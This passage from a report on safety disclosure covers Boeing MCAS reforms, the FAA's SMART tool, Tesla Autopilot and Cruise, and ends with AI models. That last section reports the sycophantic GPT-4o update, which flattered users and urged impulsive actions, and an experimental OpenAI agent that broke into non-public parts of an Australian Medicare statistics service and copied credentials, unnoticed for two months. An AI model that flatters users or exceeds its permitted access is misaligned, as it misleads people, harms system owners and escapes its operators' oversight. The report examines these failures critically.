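The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after the Ethiopian crash. A month later Congress passed a law requiring airliner makers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. The Justice Department's criminal case against Boeing lasted more than five years and ended without a trial.

### Changes to the aircraft and the training

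Boeing changed MCAS in three ways. The new version compares the two angle-of-attack vanes and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, instead of repeatedly while the reading stays high. It also cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. The first change alone would probably have prevented both accidents, because each began with a false reading from one vane.

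The FAA's safety standards show why a second sensor makes such a difference. As the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) explains, a failure that could destroy an airliner must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Investigators found that Boeing should have put MCAS failures in this "catastrophic" class. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a vane gives a false high reading once every 100,000 hours:

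- If MCAS uses one vane, a false activation is possible once every 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often.
- If MCAS compares two vanes, both have to be wrong at once. The chance of this in any hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which meets the standard.

The second calculation assumes that the vanes fail independently. Ice or a bad repair procedure could affect both, so the other two changes still matter.

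The manuals now cover MCAS, and pilots had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again, a requirement Boeing had designed the aircraft to avoid. Unlike the November 2018 bulletin, simulator training gives pilots practice at handling a moving stabilizer while several alarms distract them.

The FAA made the new software and procedures compulsory through an airworthiness directive, so airlines could not put off the work the way China Airlines had put off the work in the Airbus bulletin before the Nagoya crash.

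### What manufacturers must disclose

The new law was the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Its section 105 is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. It tells the FAA to demand "safety critical information" from any company that holds or wants a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, for an airliner. The law lists five kinds of information, and most of them closely match something that went wrong in an earlier accident:

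| What the company must submit | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| The design, purpose and failure modes of any system that controls the aircraft, or changes its path or speed, without a command from the crew | MCAS |
| The same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, including how they announce their modes | HOLD mode on the Boeing 777 |
| Any failure or operating condition that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic | A slow response to MCAS, as in Boeing's ten-second test |
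| Any poor handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it | The MAX's tendency to pitch up near a stall |
| Safety assessments of the systems in the first two rows, and of any others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | The assessment of MCAS, which Boeing spread over several documents |

The company must also report new findings and design changes that would materially alter what it has already submitted. The FAA's proposed rule to carry out the law set a deadline of three business days. Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS on 30 March 2016. Under that deadline, they would have had to report it by 4 April, more than nine months before Boeing asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the tables used to decide on training.

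Under the proposal, a change is material if it could affect an assumption about human factors or training, or the FAA's decision about how much work to delegate. This would include evidence that pilots respond more slowly than a manufacturer assumed.

Companies would have to send all this to the FAA itself, even where the agency has delegated other work to their staff. Some of the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA on the MAX knew about the ten-second test and apparently did not tell the agency. A later law, from 2024, added yearly training for such employees in ethics and in how to report safety concerns, according to Baker, McIntosh and Heibeck in *Testimony Of FAA Before The U.S. House Of Representatives*.

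Two more provisions address how MCAS went unnoticed. The FAA must check at several stages whether changes have made a system "novel or unusual". And a company that wants to modify an approved aircraft must list all new systems and intended changes in one document at the start, according to the statutory notes reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. Because this list covers only what the company knows at that stage, it would have included the original MCAS but not the redesign, which Boeing would have had to report separately.

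The section on manuals helps pilots most directly. The FAA must ensure that both the flight manual and the crew's operating manual describe any system in the first row of the table, with procedures for when it fails or operates incorrectly. Under this rule, an FAA official could not have agreed to remove MCAS from the manuals. A checklist alone, which Boeing had considered sufficient, would no longer be enough.

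The law does not require the description to be clear. The A300 manual, for example, covered the behaviour behind the Nagoya accident, but not clearly. The section on manuals also covers only systems that act without a command, so it might not apply to a confusing autothrottle mode like HOLD.

### The penalties and the unfinished rule

A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. When the FAA sets the amount, it must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. The agency must also revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement on these matters for a manufacturer. A chief technical pilot could lose their certificate under this rule, but most engineers do not hold one.

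Section 105's maximum penalty of $1 million is very little for a company that sells airliners. It applies to each violation, so a company that hides one fact about a system might owe one penalty, however many aircraft it sells with that system. By contrast, the discount that Boeing reportedly promised Southwest applied to every aircraft. A neighbouring provision is potentially much harsher, because it sets the same maximum for each aircraft that a company knowingly presents for approval when it does not match the approved design. A discrepancy like the missing "AOA DISAGREE" alert, on about 200 aircraft, could in theory lead to penalties of up to $200 million if the company had known from the start.

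The word "knowingly" could also cause difficulty in a company like Boeing, where different people knew different facts about MCAS. The FAA's proposal partly addresses this for aircraft it has already approved, by treating information as known to the company if certain people knew it, including a current manager or an employee working on the FAA's behalf. Under that rule, the ten-second test would probably have counted as known to Boeing.

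But the FAA has been slow to write the rule. The law lets the agency decide the form and timing of disclosure. The FAA published its proposal in January 2024, three years after the Act, and later extended the comment period. eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, as in force on 16 June 2026, included neither the proposed definition of safety critical information nor the new duty on companies with existing certificates. So five and a half years after Congress acted, the FAA had apparently not adopted its proposal as written.

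The delay may matter less than it seems, because the FAA says manufacturers already submit much of this information and expects the extra cost to be minimal. For the same reason, the rule might not change much. It would largely make existing practices mandatory, and investigators found that Boeing had disclosed too little about MCAS under those practices. The most useful additions are probably the direct line to the FAA and the duty to identify safety critical information specifically.

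An older rule requires manufacturers to report certain failures, including flight control malfunctions that interfere with normal control, within 24 hours. But the 24 hours start only once the manufacturer has determined that the failure occurred. The nuclear industry's reporting rule had the same weakness before Three Mile Island. Section 105 is better in this respect because, before anything has gone wrong, a company has to describe how a system could fail.

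### The criminal case against Boeing

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement made at the same time, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid penalties and compensation and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner of fraud. He was the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual.

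The victims' families had not known about the negotiations. Paul Cassell, a lawyer who represents many of them, gives their side in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*. The families went to court under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which gives victims a right to confer with prosecutors. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the department had violated that right, but later decided he had no power to give the families a remedy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled in December 2023 that it was too early for one.

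To count as victims, the families had to show that Boeing's alleged crime had caused the deaths. They argued that an honest account of MCAS would have led the FAA to require training that would have prevented both crashes, and O'Connor accepted that they were victims. The families' argument is stronger than the claim that a paragraph in the manual would have saved the aircraft. The Ethiopian crash suggests that written instructions were not enough, but nobody can know how either crew would have performed after practising in a simulator.

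On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024 because he did not think it was in the public interest.

In May 2025, the department presented a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Forkner's acquittal probably made that risk look more serious, although the evidence against a company can differ from the evidence against one employee.

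The families' lawyers objected that the department had made the agreement binding before the judge could rule on it. They also said prosecutors had not told the families about this plan. But Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal and that dozens more did not oppose it.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He disagreed with the department that the deal served the public interest, but found that the department had not acted in bad faith and that the law did not let him block a dismissal over that disagreement.

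On 31 March 2026 three Fifth Circuit judges unanimously refused to reopen the case. They held that Boeing's breach had released the department from the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. They also held that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied the families' right to confer about the new agreement. Cassell complained that the court had first told the families they were too early and then that they were too late. In May 2026 the court also refused to rehear the case, stating that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026).

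Boeing broke its first agreement with prosecutors, agreed to plead guilty, and then avoided both a conviction and a trial. That weakens the threat behind the next agreement of this kind, because a company may expect to negotiate again. The judges had little power to prevent this outcome. O'Connor could reject a guilty plea, but he could not make the government prosecute.

The financial cost is a more serious deterrent. The $1.1 billion is 1,100 times the maximum penalty for one violation of section 105, although part of it was compensation and investment in Boeing's own factories and processes. Boeing probably lost much more from the 20-month grounding. But both costs followed two crashes. A company that misleads a regulator and happens to avoid an accident may never pay either, so disclosure laws need to catch such cases before an accident.

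### Civil suits

Families have also sued Boeing for damages. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* described preparations for a third federal jury trial in Illinois over the Ethiopian crash, brought by the family of a former United Nations executive. According to the article, this trial was expected to include more evidence than the earlier ones. Families can pursue these suits even if prosecutors are unwilling to go to trial, and the suits can bring company records into open court.

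Investors have had more difficulty. They accused Boeing of concealing safety problems with the MAX fleet, and a lower court let them sue as a class. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision because neither the investors nor the lower court had met the Supreme Court's standards, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. The ruling did not clear Boeing of concealment, but many investors have too little at stake to sue alone, so losing the class action would reduce the financial threat to the company.

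### The FAA's own AI tool

In September 2026 the FAA began using an AI system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) to help plan air traffic. The FAA is responsible for aviation safety, and because its own staff use SMART, it is also the operating organisation. Section 105 covers only the makers of airliners, so it doesn't apply here.

Air Space Intelligence built SMART under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and schedules. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that the system was meant to reduce delays, not improve safety, and that FAA staff were supposed to review every suggestion before acting on it. The FAA started with three airports around Washington,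 D.C., on 21 September.

The controllers' union said it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not yet judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). In early October more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the system. In a letter quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, they wrote that frontline staff had learned of the launch "mere days in advance or not at all". The lawmakers attributed this to "several sources", all unnamed, so it is weaker evidence than the union's own statement.

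They also asked for the FAA's safety evaluations, including how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they asked how the FAA had assessed the risks, how it would test and certify the system, and whether it had measurable standards for safety and reliability. The Democrats feared that SMART might invent safety-critical information or interfere with experienced controllers' decisions.

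The FAA had planned to validate SMART for 90 days. On 10 November, after 50 days, it extended the system to all 22 en route control centres, according to a letter that 24 House Democrats sent on 24 November asking what performance data justified the decision. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that airlines and others had asked to try the system on more routes. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford named no benchmarks when Hank Johnson, a Democratic congressman, pressed him for those that showed SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that a safety officer was working on the project and that SMART was separate from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart.

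That separation is a good reason to consider SMART less dangerous than MCAS. A bad route suggestion affects a flight only if a person accepts it, and controllers can still keep the aircraft apart. Dave Riley, a retired controller interviewed by WWNO, expected SMART to be just another tool and was more concerned about the shortage of controllers. The lawmakers pressing the FAA were all Democrats questioning a Republican administration, so politics may explain some of the criticism.

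But human review is a good safeguard only if the reviewers know when the system is likely to be wrong. Boeing also relied on people to catch a system's mistakes, without telling the pilots that the system existed. The FAA has at least announced SMART publicly. The agency could answer much of the remaining criticism by publishing its risk assessment, the training it gives staff, and the results that would make it suspend the system.

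## Automated driving: what Tesla told drivers and what Cruise told regulators

Drivers who use Tesla's Autopilot also have to catch an automated system's mistakes, but without the courses and simulator sessions that pilots get. Tesla told them to keep watching the road, but gave the system a name that suggested they could relax. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), ran cars with no driver, so regulators were the people who most needed to know what the cars did. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise staff did not mention the dragging aloud when they briefed officials the next day.

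### What Autopilot does and what its name suggests

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps the car at a set speed and slows it behind other vehicles, and Autosteer keeps it in its lane. Together they make a "Level 2" system on the car industry's scale of automation, which means the system can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when necessary.

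Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that drivers must keep their hands on the steering wheel at all times, pay attention to the road and intervene when needed. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no intersections, but drivers could also use it on other roads.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, argues in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist" or "team". NHTSA did not measure how the name affected drivers, so its argument is a plausible explanation, not a finding about any particular crash.

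Tesla calls its more advanced system Full Self-Driving (FSD) but warns that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal about Tesla's safety claims. The company's chief financial officer had reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and chief executive Elon Musk had claimed 85 percent fewer crashes in a chart he showed.

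The senators, relying on a Reuters investigation, objected that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed. The federal count includes many milder crashes, which makes Tesla look safer. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. A driver who believes these figures has less reason to follow the warning to supervise the car.

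### 956 crashes and a recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set 489 of them aside, mostly because another driver was at fault, the data were inadequate, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. These also included 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

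| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road and left the road | 145 | None |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 | None |

For 109 of the crashes in the first group, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of them, long enough for a car travelling at 62 mph to cover about 450 feet, and less than two seconds in only eight. Yet in crashes where the car's data showed the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second.

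According to NHTSA, these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. So drivers could pass the checks without really watching the road. A driver might also have taken the lack of an alarm as a sign that they were paying enough attention.

The third group of crashes looks like mode confusion. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane while the driver apparently thought Autosteer was still on. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding Autosteer. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from touching the wheel.

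NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, leading to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. But the investigation did not establish whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, and inattentive drivers of ordinary cars also hit things they had time to see. Tesla did not know about every crash, because it mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. The comparison with other manufacturers is stronger evidence against Tesla's design, since it shows that Tesla could have designed Autopilot differently.

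Tesla told NHTSA that it disagreed with this analysis, but on 12 December 2023 it recalled 2,031,220 cars, every Tesla with Autosteer built up to that month. In its recall report, Tesla described the problem as a possible failure to prevent "driver misuse" and repeated that the driver is responsible for the car whenever Autosteer is on.

Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update that made alerts more prominent and Autosteer easier to switch on and off. The update also added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways or approached traffic lights and similar controls, and it suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

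NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) records that 98.6 percent of the cars had received the update by July 2025. That is much faster than China Airlines' plan to modify its A300 computers as they broke down. But in April 2024, NHTSA had opened another investigation to find out whether the recall was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds, as well as concerns from the agency's early tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if owners turned it on, and drivers could easily turn it off again.

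### The Miami verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S equipped with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

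In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million.

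Tesla replied that it would owe much less even if the verdict stood. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but disagreed about which compensation this meant:

- Tesla counted only its own share of about $43 million. Three times that is $129 million, which would make the total $172 million.
- The plaintiffs counted the full compensation of $129 million, including the part that Tesla did not have to pay. Three times that is $387 million, so the limit would not reduce the $200 million award.

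The two sides also fought over data from the crash. After seeing the evidence at issue, Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. If that is true, Tesla made an error and did not conceal the data. Even so, letting the company that may have caused a crash hold the best record of it is a problem, because a victim may not know what to ask for.

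Tesla called the verdict wrong and said the plaintiffs had blamed the car even though the driver had accepted responsibility "from day one". The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) similarly argues that Tesla does not deserve punishment, because the jury mainly blamed the driver. A manufacturer's conduct can still be bad enough to punish when the driver is mostly to blame for a crash. But McGee must have known that he was not watching the road while he looked for his phone. Better information about Autopilot might therefore have helped him less than a system that detected he had stopped watching.

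Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, filed a brief the same day arguing that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt non-standard safety features. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August.

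In California, the dispute was about the name Autopilot. A judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed the system deceptively, according to a CNBC report that the senators cited. Claims Journal reported that by February 2026 Tesla had avoided a halt to its sales in the state. The ruling weakens Tesla's argument that its warnings were enough, because a company can give accurate instructions and still mislead people about what they are buying. But the ruling was about marketing, and it doesn't show that the name caused any crash.

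### Why the Cruise car pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi could not avoid hitting her. It then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath, seriously injuring her.

The car moved because its software had misclassified the collision. In a statement reprinted by TipRanks, Cruise said that the car had classified it as a side impact, although the pedestrian had been in front of the car. It makes sense for a car to pull over after a minor side impact to avoid blocking traffic, but it should stay where it is after a frontal collision with a person. A human driver would probably have realised that the woman was under the car, or at least have got out to look.

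Cruise both made and operated the vehicles, and it held the video and the data. Outsiders could not easily check its account except by talking to witnesses.

### What Cruise told each audience

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with officials and the press. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who would brief regulators. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), those colleagues found out "on the fly" while watching the video with state and federal officials.

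Cruise's main piece of evidence was a 45-second video from several cameras that showed the whole event, including the dragging. The company treated its audiences differently:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Officials at the briefings on 3 October | Staff played the full video, or tried to, but did not mention the dragging |
| California regulators | Cruise thought they had seen the dragging, then learned that streaming problems had prevented it |
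| NHTSA | Cruise described the dragging in writing in a later "30-Day Report" |
| Journalists | Cruise showed an incomplete video and did not correct its press statement |

Cruise staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself", according to the report as quoted by Fortune (2024). This is a poor way to disclose something important, even if the video plays properly. An official watching nine small pictures for 45 seconds may miss a detail that the presenters already know about and could have stated in one sentence.

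The law firm thought Cruise was too preoccupied with showing that a human driver had hit the woman first. Early press coverage had blamed the robotaxi, so Cruise had a legitimate reason to correct it. But Cruise also had a strong interest in ending its account with that first collision, because its business depended on permits from the officials it was briefing. The firm's report criticised the company's "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

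Quinn Emanuel did not find, on the evidence it had seen, that Cruise employees meant to mislead officials at the briefings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm, and that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's. The firm's criticism of Cruise is more convincing than its conclusion about intent, because a firm has little reason to invent faults in its own client.

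California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the car's second movement. Cruise replaced senior managers. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and California's utilities commission $112,500. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine that year under an agreement with the Justice Department, in which it admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. The admission makes an innocent explanation for the whole episode harder to accept, though it doesn't directly contradict Quinn Emanuel, whose conclusion about intent concerned the spoken briefings.

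The fines came to about $2.1 million, less than 1 percent of the Miami verdict against Tesla. The suspension hurt Cruise much more, because the company could no longer run driverless cars in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024, although the cost of expanding it and growing competition also influenced that decision.

Regulators were able to act quickly once they knew about the dragging. Tesla had already told its drivers to watch the road, and many crashed anyway. Telling a regulator a missing fact can therefore achieve more than repeating a warning to drivers, provided the regulator is willing to act on that fact.

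### The crash-reporting order

Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in 2021. Before that, NHTSA heard about crashes involving automation late and inconsistently. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and robotaxi companies to report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the consequences were serious enough.

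A company has five days to report a crash involving a Level 2 or fully automated system if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For fully automated cars, it must also report within five days any crash in which a vehicle had to be towed, and it must report many of the less serious crashes monthly. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if it has not confirmed what happened.

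The order has larger penalties than the aviation disclosure duty, but it applies only after a crash and does not require companies to explain how a system might fail. A company that does not report properly can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, which would take almost 14 years to reach for a single missing report, even at the maximum daily fine.

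NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report the most serious crashes, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed away, and some minor crashes involving fully automated cars are exempt. NHTSA also stopped requiring duplicate reports and monthly reports with nothing in them, which probably saved work without losing much information. Consumer Reports (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that it now collected less data and still did not deal properly with underreporting.

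### What companies can redact

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. An outsider would learn the most about what the system did from these parts.

For almost a year, Tesla redacted every description of a crash involving its robotaxis, while all the other robotaxi companies published theirs. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information and that publishing it would cause financial harm. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reprinted them. All the Tesla robotaxis in these crashes had a safety monitor on board.

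In seven of the crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In one other, a car reversed into the Tesla's path, and in another, a dog ran in front of it. In six, the Tesla hit an object such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck while driving itself, though one of these crashes followed a punctured tyre. In the last two, remote operators had taken control, and they drove one car into a fence and the other into a construction barricade.

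The redactions had therefore hidden some facts that made Tesla look better and some that made it look worse. The two remote-operator crashes are probably the most useful to outsiders, because they show that a human backup can cause an accident too. Tesla has continued to seek confidentiality, asking NHTSA in its March 2026 *Request for Confidential Treatment* to protect data about eight other reported incidents. The senators complained in June that the company still regularly redacted details of crashes involving FSD.

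### What the crash data can show

The reports are good at alerting NHTSA to a possible defect. A cluster of crashes into parked fire engines, for example, is a reason to investigate even if nobody knows how many miles the cars have driven. But the reports cannot show which company's cars are safest, because the order does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars travel. A company with 100 crashes in 100 million miles has a quarter of the crash rate of one with 20 crashes in 5 million miles, but the reports show it with five times as many crashes.

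Differences in recording equipment also distort crash counts. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. A company with better data could therefore look more dangerous under the order.

The 30-second rule covers some crashes that a company's own figures may leave out. According to the senators, Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on during the five seconds before it. A driver who sees a collision coming may switch the system off, or may override it without realising. Up to 12 of the 55 accidental Autosteer overrides that NHTSA studied were followed by a crash five seconds or more later, so a five-second limit might have missed those crashes.

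In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) kept the order unchanged despite requests to revise it. The agency called the order an early-warning system and said that requiring companies to report mileage would change its purpose and increase their burden. It also declined to require independent checks of the reports, arguing that they would delay urgent information and that it could investigate further when necessary. Omitting these checks is reasonable for the first report of a crash, but Cruise's false report shows why NHTSA needs a way to check important reports later.

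NHTSA was also planning to turn the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation. According to Mondaq, the agency had earlier said that the new rule might require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled. By May 2026 it had not published a proposal.

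## AI models and agents: what developers tell the people who run them

Developers of AI models have mostly decided for themselves what to report, whereas companies that run automated cars have to tell a regulator about serious crashes. A model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude produces text or computer code in response to instructions. An AI agent is a model that can also use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps.

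Many of the people who run these systems work for deployers, which are companies that build a service on another company's model, such as a bank with an automated help desk. Others are office staff who give an agent a job and check the result. Developers' own staff also run agents, sometimes more than a thousand at once, to train and test new models. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during this work and affected outsiders who did not know an agent was using their systems.

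### Behaviour that developers have to discover

Boeing's engineers decided what MCAS would do, so the company could have described it accurately. Developers don't decide an AI model's behaviour this directly. They train the model on huge amounts of text, adjust it by rewarding good answers, and then test it to find out what it does.

Tests can miss a lot. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that some behaviour appears only over time, when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools to use. Researchers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but CSIS warns that future models may learn to leave things out of it.

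Developers therefore keep looking for problems after release. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. The search covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it finds them after users have encountered them.

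Models also change. An airline has to install new software on its aircraft, but a developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight. Deployers can often stay on a version fixed at a particular date for a while, but people who use ChatGPT generally get whatever version OpenAI is running that day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to replace GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with a new version. In the release notes, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" to the way the model responded, which would make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including some very bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and started to restore the previous version the next day.

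In a post-mortem published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattering users. Its early explanation was that several training changes had looked good separately but had together made the model more sycophantic.

In this kind of training, each answer gets a score, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan:

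- Honest criticism scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval.
- Flattery scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on user approval.
- On the main signal alone, criticism wins by 0.8 to 0.5.
- If the two signals count equally, flattery wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the version despite the testers' vague warning, and later called this the wrong decision.

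OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to tell users about changes even when they seemed small, to explain known limitations, and to consider stopping a release over problems with a model's behaviour.

Better release notes would not have helped much here, since OpenAI could not describe a fault it had not measured. It could have mentioned its testers' doubts, but users would have learned very little from "slightly off". The quick reversal helped far more, but it depended on the fault being obvious to a very large number of people. If an update made a model slightly worse at, say, summarising medical notes, a deployer might not notice for months.

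### The agent in the Medicare system

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, describes one of the model's tasks. The model was supposed to use published statistics to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia.

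When the model had trouble finding the figures, it examined source code and other technical information, and got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. There it ran commands, copied internal files and login credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

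OpenAI's staff were the operators, and for about two months they did not know what their agent had done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives the main dates:

- On 18 June the model got into the Medicare service.
- In August OpenAI found out, while reviewing old training runs after a more serious incident in July.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the service.
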